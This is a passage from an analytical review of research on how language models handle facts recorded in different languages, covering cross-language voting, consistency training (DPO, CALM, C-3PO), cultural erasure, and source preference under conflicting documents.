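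Their ceiling is an even less reliable measure of knowledge. The questions come from GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, so four random guesses would include the right option 68% of the time. The voting results are more informative, and they got worse as Gao and colleagues added languages. They explain that often only a few of the other languages help, especially when the majority is wrong, so adding more languages can add more wrong votes.

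Choosing fewer languages can avoid this. In another of Diskind and colleagues' methods, the model first names the three languages it expects to be most useful. On ECLeKTic, at least one of the three produced the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 79.3% for all twelve. But with three languages, the minority-aware rule discarded far fewer of the right answers available, so it picked correctly 54.8% of the time, slightly more often than with all twelve. On CLIKE, where most languages have a record of the fact, voting across all of them was better by 1.7 points.

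### Telling the model that the majority may be wrong

Both rules for combining answers were prompts. For the majority vote, the researchers gave the model all the answers and told it to pick the most frequent one. For the minority-aware rule, they told it that the majority answer was not necessarily correct and that knowledge of the topic might be more common or accurate in particular languages, and they required it to justify its choice. No program counted the votes, so the model could miscount or draw on its own knowledge of the subject.

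The results were almost the same. The minority-aware rule was 0.7 points better on single-language facts and 0.2 points worse on widely recorded ones. Diskind and colleagues suggest that the correct answer to a question about local knowledge may appear in only a few languages. That is plausible, but the difference is only about one standard error. It also varied by language with no clear pattern. The rule was 5.4 points better for questions in Japanese and 3.4 points worse for questions in Indonesian.

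A translation error suggests that the prompt's wording had little influence. The Hindi version of the minority-aware prompt omits "necessarily" and states that the correct answer is not the one most responses chose. If the model had followed this instruction, it would have rejected the most common answer every time, and its score would presumably have dropped sharply. It scored 48.4% on questions in Hindi, compared with 48.7% under the majority prompt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about rules that change how much each vote counts, such as giving a German answer five times the weight of the others.

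A rule that relies on a model's judgement may also favour some languages over others. Gao and colleagues had models compare their own answers in pairs and choose a winner. Llama 3.1 70B chose its French answer 41.9% of the time when that answer was right and 38.2% when it was wrong, but it chose its Swahili answer less often when it was right (10.8%) than when it was wrong (15.0%). Only one of the three models, a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, preferred correct answers in every language tested. Diskind and colleagues' method may reduce this bias because the model translates each answer back into the user's language before the vote.

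### Choosing a language before answering

A model can also choose one language to reason in instead of voting across several. In the origin-based method, Diskind and colleagues warned the model that the fact might not be recorded in English or another popular language. They asked it to consider where the knowledge probably came from, choose a suitable language, reason in that language, and translate the answer back.

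This worked for a question about the fourth ingredient in Gloriao, a Portuguese drink made with burnt sugar, boiled water and a spirit called *aguardente*. Working in English, the model answered lemon zest. When it reasoned about the drink's origin, it chose to work in Portuguese and considered both coffee and lemon peel before correctly choosing coffee.

On ECLeKTic, a single answer of this kind was right 53.1% of the time. This was 5.5 points better than going through English and almost equal to the majority vote across twelve languages, which needs twelve answers and a step to combine them. For facts recorded in one language, guessing the right language therefore worked about as well as consulting all twelve.

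The model even scored 2.1 points higher when it reasoned about origin than when it was told the source language. Diskind and colleagues take this as evidence that models can choose useful languages for themselves. But the comparison may not be entirely fair, because the origin-based prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and the published prompt for answering through a given language does not. When the model chose a language without first reasoning about origin, it scored about 50%, slightly lower than when it was given the source language. On CLIKE, reasoning about origin made almost no difference. The model scored 70.4% with it and 70.6% when it chose a language freely.

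Translating questions into English before answering helped some models but not others. When Piratla and colleagues tested this on ECLeKTic, the share of cases that DeepSeek-R1 got right in both the source language and the other language rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. GPT-5's share fell slightly, from 50.9% to 50.1%.

The best result in Diskind and colleagues' experiment came from combining language choice with voting. The model reasoned about the fact's origin 13 separate times, and the minority-aware rule then combined the answers. This scored 59.3%, 5.3 points more than the same rule applied to one answer through each language. Voting was useful here because the model could take several answers from the languages most likely to have the fact.

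The answers had to be separate, though. In another method, the model answered in its chosen language and then in English within a single response. The two answers were the same in 99% of cases, so by Barnett's test the English one added almost nothing.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Voting also made answers more alike across languages. When the model answered directly, its answers to the same question in two languages agreed 49.8% of the time, compared with 74.1% after the vote across all languages. Most of this increase came from better accuracy, since two correct answers usually agree. Diskind and colleagues calculated that better accuracy alone would have raised agreement to 68.1%, leaving six points unexplained.

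They regard this extra consistency as a benefit because it makes a system more predictable. But correct answers almost always agree with each other and almost never with wrong ones, so the extra agreement presumably came mostly from pairs of wrong answers. A Spanish speaker and a Japanese speaker would more often receive the same mistake and could not discover it by comparing answers. Training a model on the winning answer, as in *CALM* (2025), may make such a mistake harder to remove.

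### Tests in smaller languages

Most experiments on voting across languages use mathematics or facts in widely spoken languages. *x1* (2026) reports that voting across ten languages substantially raised mathematics scores. The researchers did not try voting on their cultural tests, which were not designed for use in several languages.

The competition *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) included some smaller languages. It extended BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge built from local people's answers, to 33 language-region pairs, with additions including Basque, Irish and Tamil. Sixty-two teams submitted final results.

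In the winning multiple-choice system, GPT-5-mini answered each question, a majority vote across regions corrected inconsistent answers, and three copies of a model debated the remaining errors. The system averaged 94.8% on the new questions, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4.1 without these steps. It did better on Ireland (98.5% against 91.1%) but worse on Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Ousidhoum and colleagues give results only for the whole system, so the effect of the vote is unknown. As in the original BLEnD, the multiple-choice key also leaves out minority answers within a culture, so even a perfect score would not show that the system could keep a minority answer.

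In the short-answer part, another team chose its voters for their local knowledge. A general model, a model for the continent, and a model for the country or a neighbouring culture each answered the question. They then revised one another's answers, and a final step selected one answer. The panel scored 54.8% in Irish, compared with 41.0% for GPT-4.1, and 79.2% in Singaporean Tamil, compared with 65.2%. But its average over all languages was lower, at 55.1% compared with 59.5%.

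Much of the knowledge that GPT-4.1 failed to give in Irish was available from it in English, so the local model was not the only source. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% on the same questions about Ireland in English, more than the panel scored in either language. Asking it in English would therefore have recovered more of this knowledge than the panel did.

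## What happens when agreement across languages becomes a training target

Training on the result of a vote changes the model itself, unlike voting alone. Some methods use a correct answer that loses the vote as an example of what not to say. In the dubbing example, the model would learn to reject "Tobias Meister" in favour of "Manfred Lehmann", even in German.

### From a lost vote to a rejected answer

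Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It adjusts the model so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. In a widely used version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), training reduces this loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

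Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer to question *q*, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. *π* is the probability the model now gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave that answer before training. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a smaller *β* lets the model move further from its starting point.

Suppose that in German the model starts with a probability of 90% for Meister and 5% for Lehmann, and that the vote has made Lehmann the preferred answer. The loss begins at 0.69, as it does for every pair, because the formula measures only the change from the starting model. The model's initial confidence in Meister therefore does not protect that answer. With *β* at 0.1, the loss is still 0.56 when the two names have become equally likely, so more training on this pair would make Lehmann the more likely answer.

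A short training run may not get that far with a single pair. But training on some questions also changes a model's answers to others. If most of the pairs train a model to give the same answer in German that it would have given in English, it may start doing so on questions that nobody put to a vote.

### Agreement as a reward in mathematics

The case for this kind of training is strongest in mathematics, where no language has special evidence. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, used 1,000 English mathematics problems without their solutions. The model translated the problems itself and then solved each one 32 times in each of ten languages. A solution that ended in answer *y* earned the reward

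$$R(y) = \log\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} p_k(y)\right)$$

where *L* is the number of languages and $p_k(y)$ is the share of solutions in language *k* that reached *y*. The reward depends only on how common an answer is, and nobody tells the model which answers are right.

Rewarding agreement across languages raised average accuracy on a separate set of problems by 7.8 points for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15.1 points for one with 7 billion and 21.7 points for one with 14 billion. In the largest model, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 65.6% in Bengali and from 21.8% to 44.6% in Telugu. Swahili accuracy also rose in that model but fell from 19.8% to 17.6% in the 7-billion one. Some of the gain may have come from tidier answers rather than better reasoning, since before this training the 7-billion model scored lower in Spanish and Russian than the 1.5-billion one. But rewarding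 agreement within each language separately added only 4.6 points in the 7-billion model, so most of its improvement depended on agreement across languages.

The same reward would favour the wrong name in the invented vote on Brad Pitt's German voice. Lehmann has five-twelfths of the answers and gets about −0.9, while Meister has one-twelfth and gets about −2.5. But Elhady and colleagues used a method that compares each solution only with other solutions to the same prompt. If all 32 German answers named Meister, they would get equal rewards and the German prompt would produce no change. If two of the 32 named Lehmann, those two would get higher rewards than the rest, and training would make Lehmann more likely in German. This kind of training therefore has less effect than DPO on an answer that the model never varies, though changes learned from the other languages could still alter it.

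Safety is another area where a developer wants the same answer in every language, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English should also refuse it in Bengali. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to agree across languages for this purpose.

### Majority answers as targets

*CALM* describes training a model on its own majority answer. The model answered each multiple-choice question three times each in English, Chinese and French, writing out its reasoning. The researchers treated the option with the most votes as the preferred answer. They paired it with each losing answer, translating the winning explanation into the loser's language, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. If the model got a question right only in Chinese, the Chinese pair would mark the right answer as rejected.

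Training Llama 3 8B to agree across languages raised its average accuracy from 58.2% to 61.5% on medical exam questions in English and Chinese, and from 58.8% to 62.7% on commonsense questions in six languages. Accuracy improved in Italian, German and Japanese, although the researchers had not trained the model in them. But the order of training seems to matter. When they trained on English, French and Chinese one after another, accuracy in Japanese ended at 44.0%, below the original model's 49.2%.

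Many of the targets were wrong. The majority answer was only slightly more accurate than the answer in a single language, and before this training the Llama model answered about 60% of the English medical questions correctly, so probably at least a third of the medical targets were wrong. In one commonsense question, the model has to choose what a farmer who could raise a good chicken was not ready to "move up" to. The correct option is a cow, but the majority answer was a rooster, and the model was trained to prefer this to a hen.

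*CALM* suggests that pairs with an incorrect target can still help, because the explanation for the rooster at least recognised that the farmer would be moving on to something harder. Training on only the pairs with a correct target gave similar results. For Llama on the English medical questions, accuracy was 62.5% with the correct pairs and 63.5% with all of them. But dropping the incorrect pairs also leaves less training data, so the comparison does not show that wrong targets are harmless. *CALM* also does not report how often a rejected answer was right, which is the figure needed to measure suppression.

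The influence ran mostly from English to the other languages. English answers made up a third of the votes on the medical questions but 58% of Llama's winning answers. Chinese accounted for 47% of the medical training pairs and English for 21%. Most pairs therefore trained the model to change its answer in Chinese or French, often to one it had first given in English. That is probably the right direction for medical knowledge.

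*CALM* limits the method to questions whose answers do not depend on culture. This excludes locale-dependent questions, such as what the emergency number is, if a developer can identify them in a large collection. It does not clearly exclude single-language facts. The question about Pitt's German voice could pass as culture-independent, and the majority answer across languages can easily be wrong.

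### More agreement with less accuracy

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) later tested the same method in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, with less encouraging results. They used five models and a version of the MMLU exam translated into 12 languages. The table shows the change in points after training. Consistency here means how similarly a model ranks the possible answers in different languages.

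| Model | Consistency | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +4.2 | 0.0 | +4.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +3.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +1.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −2.2 | −5.0 |

Every model became more consistent, but only one became more accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in accuracy to votes from low-resource languages, in which models may do little better than guess. That explanation fits this experiment poorly because they had already excluded Swahili and Yoruba, the two languages in which most of the models were guessing. Wrong answers shared across the remaining languages could have had the same effect.

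Another of their experiments shows how little a rise in consistency reveals about the truth of the answers. They developed a method that takes no vote. It multiplies the probabilities that a model gives an answer in two languages, so a confident language counts for more than an uncertain one, and it lets the developer choose which language should move towards the other. They tried it on English and Swahili:

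| Which language moves more | Consistency, from 49.4 to | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English towards Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Swahili towards English | 56.6 | about the same | +4.2 |

The setting with the highest consistency did by far the most damage. A developer who watched only that number would have chosen it.

Moving the model's Swahili answers towards its English ones worked because these were exam questions and the model knew more of the answers in English. For a fact recorded only in Swahili, it would be better to move the English answer towards the Swahili one. Liu and colleagues do not test such facts, but they warn that strict consistency may erase differences between languages that ought to remain.

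### Cultural erasure without a vote

Cross-lingual alignment is training or steering that brings a model's internal representations of different languages closer together. It can make a model lose local answers even when it doesn't compare answers across languages. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested four such methods on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They measured *cultural erasure*, the loss of a model's ability to give locally correct answers, as the fall in its score on BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge built from local people's answers. They measured the benefits of alignment with Global MMLU, the translated exam. The scores are percentages, averaged over Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

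| Method | Global MMLU | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Training on the same instructions in every language | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| Making translations look alike in a middle layer | 61.2 | 45.0 |
| Preferring replies in the language of the question | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| Steering the internal state towards English | 59.1 | 47.0 |

Every method raised the exam score and lowered the BLEnD score. The largest gain was 2.3 points and the largest loss was 3.4. Losses also differed between languages. The method that prefers replies in the language of the question lowered the BLEnD score by 7.2 points in Arabic, where the correct answers came from Algeria, but by only 0.7 in Chinese.

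Han and colleagues treat the exam as a measure of universal knowledge, but Singh and colleagues found that some of its questions depend on knowledge of Western culture. A model that leans more towards English could gain on those questions without learning anything universal. The cause of the BLEnD losses is also uncertain. All three training methods used instructions and replies first written in English, so translated text alone does not explain why two of them caused much larger losses than the third. But the researchers trained those two at ten times the learning rate of the third. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model, so the higher rate may have caused some of the losses that they attribute to alignment.

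A more basic objection is that the questions may not measure what a model knows. Han and colleagues removed the country from each question to test whether a model infers the place from the language. "What is the emergency number in Greece?" would become "What is the emergency number?", asked in Greek. But a model that answers 911 may know the Greek number and have changed only its assumption about where the user lives. For some languages, the answer key also makes a doubtful assumption. It uses the answers of people in Spain to mark questions in Spanish, although a user who writes in Spanish may well live in Mexico.

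One of their own results supports this reading. About 40% of the questions had an option that matched life in the United States or Britain, and models picked that option more often as alignment training went on. This looks like a change in the models' default answers rather than a loss of knowledge. It still harms users who do not think to name their country, but it is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

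### Steering at different layers

Han and colleagues tried to restore the local answers by steering. For each language, they averaged the difference between the model's internal states on questions with and without the country's name. Adding this average difference to the model's state during a new question has roughly the effect of a hint about where the user is.

The choice of layer made a large difference. In the model trained on the same instructions in every language, the hint raised the BLEnD score from 46.9% to 48.1% at layer 20 of 48, and to 54.5% at layer 28. Steering towards English worked best at layer 20. The researchers' explanation is that the two adjustments point along nearly the same line in the earlier layers, so each interferes with the other, but are close to perpendicular around layer 28. Applying each at its best layer gave this model 60.1% on the exam and 54.4% on BLEnD,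 both well above the original Gemma's scores.

However, the local hint at layer 28 raised the BLEnD score by 7.6 points for both the original Gemma and the model that had lost most from alignment, so the gap between them stayed at 3.4 points. With both adjustments, the gap was 4.5 points. Steering therefore supplied a clue that none of the models had been using, and it did not reverse the effects of alignment.

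Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural knowledge is permanently lost. The remaining gap is consistent with that, but the model may still contain knowledge that this kind of hint failed to recover. Naming the country in the question would test this more directly.

### Letting the more consistent language teach

Soegeng and colleagues use agreement in a way that could, in principle, favour a minority answer. They compare only English and one local language, and what counts is how far the answers within each language agree among themselves. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question several times in both. For *N* answers in one language, the consistency score is

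$$C = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\big(e(a_i), e(a_j)\big)$$

where $e(a_i)$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of answer $a_i$, and the cosine is close to 1 when two answers mean nearly the same. The language with the higher score supplies the target, which is the answer most similar to its fellows. The researchers translated it into the other language and trained the model there to criticise its old answer and replace it with the new one.

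Under this rule, a German answer that never varies would score higher than English answers that name several different actors. But the score measures repetition, so a wrong answer could also score high if the model keeps repeating it.

Scores on BLEnD questions asked in English rose for all 16 regions, for example from 52.7 to 61.6 for Spain and from 40.7 to 44.7 for Ethiopia. Soegeng and colleagues report an average gain of 5.03 points, but the gain calculated from their table is 5.37. These questions name the country, so the improvement can't come only from a change in which country the model assumes by default.

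In the local languages, the results were mixed at best. The published average rises slightly, from 45.7 to 45.9, but it includes Britain and the United States, whose local language is English. Without them, it falls from 40.7 to 40.5. Scores rose in five of the remaining 14 regions, most of all in Spain and Mexico, and fell in nine:

| Region and language | Before | After | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
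| Spain (Spanish) | 62.9 | 72.3 | 1,269, shared with Mexico |
| China (Chinese) | 60.1 | 55.7 | 883 |
| West Java (Sundanese) | 28.6 | 25.1 | 1 |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 24.6 | 21.3 | 72 |
| Assam (Assamese) | 16.6 | 13.4 | 1 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 4.24 | 1.69 | 91 |

Soegeng and colleagues attribute the losses in the smallest languages to scarce data. A model trained on thousands of examples in other languages can lose some of its ability in a language that hardly appears, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. This explanation is plausible for Assamese and Sundanese, which had one example each. It also means that the filter did not suppress Assamese knowledge in the usual sense, because hardly any Assamese answers lost a comparison.

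A scarcity of examples cannot explain every decline, since Chinese fell by 4.4 points with 883 examples. Arabic had the most local-language examples, and its BLEnD score rose by about a point, but its accuracy on Global MMLU fell from 53.3% to 47.0%.

The researchers also trained a version with targets picked at random instead of by consistency. It averaged 55.9 in English, compared with 58.9 for the full method and 53.6 for the untrained model. Choosing by consistency therefore accounts for about three points of the English gain, and the rest presumably came from practice in criticising and correcting answers. In the local languages, both versions averaged 45.9. The choice of target probably did not cause the losses there, but only averages are available for this comparison, and a gain in Spanish could offset a loss in Amharic.

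The published counts seem to refer to the language in which the model was trained. If so, English supplied the target in about four cases out of five, so it is odd that the benefits appeared mostly in English. Perhaps the fifth of examples that trained the model to give local answers in English were unusually useful, or perhaps any training on questions about these countries helps most in the language the model handles best.

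### One answer to questions that have several

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) provides the most direct test of what consensus training does to local knowledge. A model that knows its user is British may name Shakespeare when the user asks in English about literature, but Cervantes when the same user asks in Spanish. The paper's method, C-3PO, aims to correct this fault by training a model to give such a user the same answer in every language.

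The researchers took multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, removed references to countries, and put them to a model in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian. The option the model chose in the most languages became the preferred answer, provided that it was chosen in at least two languages and there was no tie. For each language, the rejected answer was the one the model had given or, if that matched the preferred answer, another option picked at random. To stop languages whose answers usually prevailed from dominating the training, the researchers also dropped some questions until the corrections were spread more evenly.

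Most of these questions, such as "What is the most popular sport?", have answers that depend on the locale, so the winning option is just the answer the model gives most often, not an estimate of the truth.

Agreement across languages rose in all three models that the researchers trained. The researchers report agreement on a scale that subtracts agreement by chance. In plain percentages, the share of answers that matched between two languages rose during training from roughly 48% to 55% for Qwen 2.5 3B, 56% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 69% to 74% for Gemma 2 27B. The models also became more consistent when they answered without options to choose from.

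To find out what harm this did, Resck and colleagues went back to the original BLEnD questions, which name the country. They tested questions about the eight countries associated with the training languages separately from questions about the other countries in BLEnD. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Training countries, before | After | Other countries, before | After |
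|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 62.7 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.7 | 71.1 | 65.7 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 56.7 |

On the knowledge test, Qwen barely changed and Gemma lost about two points. Llama lost 7.8 points on the training countries and 5.5 on the others, too much to be chance. The questions named the country, so a changed assumption about where the user lives cannot explain the drop. Llama also became worse at following the prompt when it stated the user's country, choosing an answer from that country 49.9% of the time before training and 43.1% after. The knowledge test apparently used BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, which exist only in English, so it does not show what happened to the same knowledge in Persian or Korean.

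It is unclear why Llama was worst affected. The researchers suggest that its answers had leaned most strongly towards the culture of each language, so making them agree disrupted more of its knowledge. They also point out that Llama officially supports only two of the eight languages.

### Weighting the votes by confidence

Resck and colleagues then trained Llama again from the start with a softer rule. Instead of giving each language one vote, they added up the probabilities that the model gave each option in each language, and weighted each language by its certainty:

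$$S(a) = \sum_{l} w_l \, p_l(a), \qquad w_l = 1 - \frac{H(p_l)}{\log 4}$$

The entropy *H* is greatest when all four options are equally likely, and the language then gets a weight of 0. When the model is certain, *H* is zero and the weight is 1.

Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 97% in one language, while in each of the other seven it gives the same wrong option 40% and splits the rest evenly. A plurality vote picks the wrong option by seven to one. Under the soft rule, the confident language has a weight of about 0.88 and each of the others about 0.04, so the correct option wins by 0.91 to 0.12. But if the model gives the wrong option 70% in each of the seven languages, their weights rise to about 0.32 each and the wrong option wins by 1.58 to 1.08. The soft rule can therefore keep a correct minority answer when the model is unsure in the other languages, but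 not when it is fairly confident in the same wrong answer across them.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that uncertainty is correlated with error. On their exam questions, Qwen 2.5 14B had an average entropy of 0.41 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. The maximum for four options is 1.39.

With the soft rule, Llama scored 67.9% on the training countries and 60.3% on the others, avoiding at least two-thirds of the loss. It followed the user's stated country 48.2% of the time. Agreement across languages did not change significantly. This version also dropped questions on which the two leading options were close and, in languages that already agreed with the consensus, rejected the model's second choice instead of a random option. The researchers did not separately test which of the three changes preserved the knowledge. The soft rule was used in a fresh training run, which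 did less damage but did not restore anything the first run had removed.

### Whose answers become the targets

C-3PO's vote privileged no language, but the answers it selected still favored some countries over others. Before training, 10.2% of Qwen's answers matched life in the United States, compared with 14.3% of the answers the vote selected as training targets. The share also rose from 11.4% to 13.7% for Llama and from 13.6% to 17.3% for Gemma. Northern Nigeria's share fell from 3.2% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 2.6% to 1.6% for Llama, but rose slightly for Gemma. The two sets of figures come from different questions, so small differences mean little, but the United States' share increased in all three models.

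The trained models did not take on this tilt. No country's share of their answers moved by more than 1.2 points, and Gemma chose American answers slightly less often than before. The experiment ran only one round of light training on about a thousand questions, which may be too little for the effect to appear. The effect would have more chances to build up if a developer repeated the process, using each model's answers as the next model's targets.

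Resck and colleagues warn that a developer could misuse their method by replacing the consensus with a chosen answer, imposing one culture's view in every language under the name of consistency. They recommend training for consistency across languages only where an explicit description of the user settles which culture's answer is correct, and they advise developers to check the distribution of countries in a model's answers before releasing it. However, C-3PO's own training questions did not name a country or a user.

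## How models and their builders select among sources in different languages

A model with web search can tell a user who dubs Brad Pitt in German without having learned it in training, because the search can retrieve a German page about Tobias Meister. The user gets the answer only if the model relies on that page rather than on one in another language. Developers make a related choice much earlier, when they decide which pages to train a model on.

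### One document in each language

In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built WALDO, a test of how a model chooses between two documents. Its roughly 12,000 questions are about facts that editors have added to French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia since 2020 but that are missing from the English article on the same subject. The model receives both articles in random order. The researchers ask each question once in English and once in the other language, and count how often the answer gives the added fact. To keep a model from answering from memory, they used only facts that postdated its training and questions that it got wrong without the articles.

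In a second version of the test, another model rewrote the English article to contradict the fact. For example, according to Japanese Wikipedia, Shintaro Tsuji, founder of the company behind Hello Kitty, spoke against war in an interview on TV Tokyo. In the altered English article, the interview was on Nippon TV.

When the English article lacked the fact, the five larger models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) found it in the other article about equally often whichever of the two languages the question was in. Three open models with 8 billion parameters found it 12 to 18 points less often when asked in English. When the articles conflicted, all eight models strongly favoured the one in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 55.7 points less often when asked in English.

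The researchers repeated the test on 100 questions with four more web pages in the prompt, two in each language. The table shows how often some of the models gave the original fact.

| Model | English article silent, asked in the other language (%) | Silent, asked in English (%) | Articles conflict, asked in the other language (%) | Conflict, asked in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.4 | 95.1 | 84.9 | 16.8 |
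| GPT-4.1 | 95.2 | 90.6 | 75.5 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 10.5 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 59.8 | 41.3 | 51.7 | 7.4 |

The larger models thus treat a claim that other languages omit differently from one that they contradict, which a rule requiring a majority of all languages does not do. When sources conflict in the main test, each side has one article, so there is no majority to follow, and the language of the question decides which article the models favour. A Japanese speaker usually receives the local account, while an English speaker who asks the same question does not.

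This preference can also lead a model to repeat errors. Ki and colleagues reversed the setup, putting the original fact in the English article and the altered one in the other article. GPT-5.5 then gave the original fact 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% when asked in the other language. Someone who asks in Bengali is therefore less likely to be given mistakes from English articles but more likely to be given mistakes from Bengali ones.

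The conflicts in WALDO are artificial, and the altered facts are as plausible as the real ones. A model that sees only the two articles has no good way to tell which is right, so the best reply would report both. In a real dispute, one article might cite a better source or be more recent, and a model might use that.

### Training a model to ignore the language of the question

Ki and colleagues tried two remedies on the three open models, using questions on which the models had shown the preference. The first was to switch off the eight attention heads in each model that contributed most to the preference. Attention heads are the components that move information from one part of a text to another. The gap between languages was about 60 points, and switching off these heads narrowed it by 4.8 points on average. Switching off eight random heads narrowed it by one or two.

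The second remedy was a short round of extra training, which nearly closed the gap, cutting it from 63.0 points to 1.5 in Llama 3.1. The training rewarded the original fact when the question was in English, and one version also penalised the altered fact. But the original fact was always in the non-English article in the training examples, so a model could have learned simply to favour whichever article was not in English.

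The researchers report that the improvement carried over to the test with swapped roles, but this does not rule out that explanation, because the gap measures only whether the answers in two languages differ. A model that always followed the non-English article would be right in both languages in the ordinary test and wrong in both in the swapped one, so its gap would be zero in both tests. The method also requires a known right answer for every training example, which is missing when two sources disagree.

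### Preferences for particular languages

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) tested 12 models on conflicting statements in Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. The researchers inserted two sentences, one in each language, into bilingual collections of news articles up to about 25,000 words long. The sentences gave different surnames for the same invented person, such as the first singer of a band called Cinderfax. The researchers then swapped the languages of the two sentences. If the model's answer changed so that it still matched the sentence in, say, Chinese, they counted language as the deciding factor.

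The models almost never mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.2 gave both names in 13 of 2,400 answers with the longest collections and in none with the shortest. The prompt had asked only for a name, but models still missed most conflicts when the researchers removed that instruction. Explicitly asking a model to look for contradictions works better. Östling and Kurfalı cite an earlier test in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions.

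They also conclude that something other than language decided at least 90% of cases, which would make WALDO's results look exceptional. That figure seems to rest on a wrong total. They divide 97, the highest number of cases that language decided for any pair of languages, by 1,200 comparisons. But by their own description, 1,200 covers all ten pairs, and each pair has only 120. Language would then have decided up to 81% of a pair's cases. That maximum comes from GPT-5 mini, which favored English over Russian 93 times and Russian over English four times. Other models and pairs showed weaker effects.

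Overall, the 12 models preferred every other language to Russian, and in the longest collections they preferred Chinese most. Several models also favoured the language of the question. GPT-5 nano, for instance, rarely chose the Russian sentence unless the question was in Russian. The amount of training text cannot fully explain these preferences, because models often preferred Turkish to English. The news articles were all translations from English and the invented surnames sounded English, so the ranking of languages might change with other material.

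A model can also overlook a document when it cites its sources. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six open models an English question, several relevant documents and a sentence from a report answering the question. They had checked which document supported the sentence, and measured how often each model cited it. Llama 3.3 70B cited the right document 85.9% of the time when everything was in English. When the researchers translated only that document, the rate fell to 77.4% for French and 67.3% for Swahili. The rate for Aya 23, a small model, fell from 60.0% to 22.4% for Swahili. Some of the loss may come from poor machine translation, but models also cited English documents irrelevant to the question. A reader who follows the citations is less likely to reach the Swahili source.

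### A document against the model's memory

If a model has already learned the English account, a local document has to override it. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts between learned answers and documents in six models and ten languages. On factual questions, models that had learned the right answer kept it only 13.4% of the time after reading a false document in the same language, while models that had learned the wrong answer corrected it 81.0% of the time after reading a true one. Models mostly adopt what the document says, so a good local page found by a search tool can correct them, but a bad page can mislead them about as easily.

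Documents in another language were also persuasive, though less so in some cases. Chinese, Japanese and Bengali documents were much less effective at correcting factual errors than reasoning errors, while Icelandic and Swahili documents corrected both about equally well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text matters most for reasoning, and similarity between languages for facts. A difference in script explains the factual results at least as well. Chinese, Japanese and Bengali are the only ones of the ten languages not written in the Latin alphabet, and the answers to the factual questions are mostly names, which a model has to convert between scripts.

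*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested models on territorial disputes, using Wikipedia articles in 49 languages. Models gave more consistent answers, with less geopolitical bias, when they received articles in several languages instead of only the language of the question. Many of these disputes have no answer that all sides accept, so the result doesn't show that a wider range of sources makes a model more accurate.

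### When one side has more documents

Real searches often return more pages supporting one answer than another, and several of the extra pages may be copies. The clearest experiments on this use only English documents.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, gave Llama 3.3 70B questions with two correct answers. For example, Michael Jordan's birth year has two correct answers: 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. For each question, the model received one document supporting the first answer and one to three supporting the second. All the documents were accurate, and a reply counted as correct only if it included both answers. As the second answer gained documents, the score fell by up to 8%, because the model more often left out the answer with a single document. A modest majority of documents therefore suppressed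 some correct answers, though far fewer than a strict vote would have.

Models may be responding to repetition rather than to the number of independent sources. In Schuster, Gautam and Markert's *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 13 open models read conflicting tables about invented people, places and organisations. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media account, the models tended to prefer the agency. The researchers then strengthened the other side in three ways:

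- They added a second copy of the table, attributed to a different account. All 13 models switched to the accounts' version.
- They printed the table once and named both accounts above it. The models stayed with the agency.
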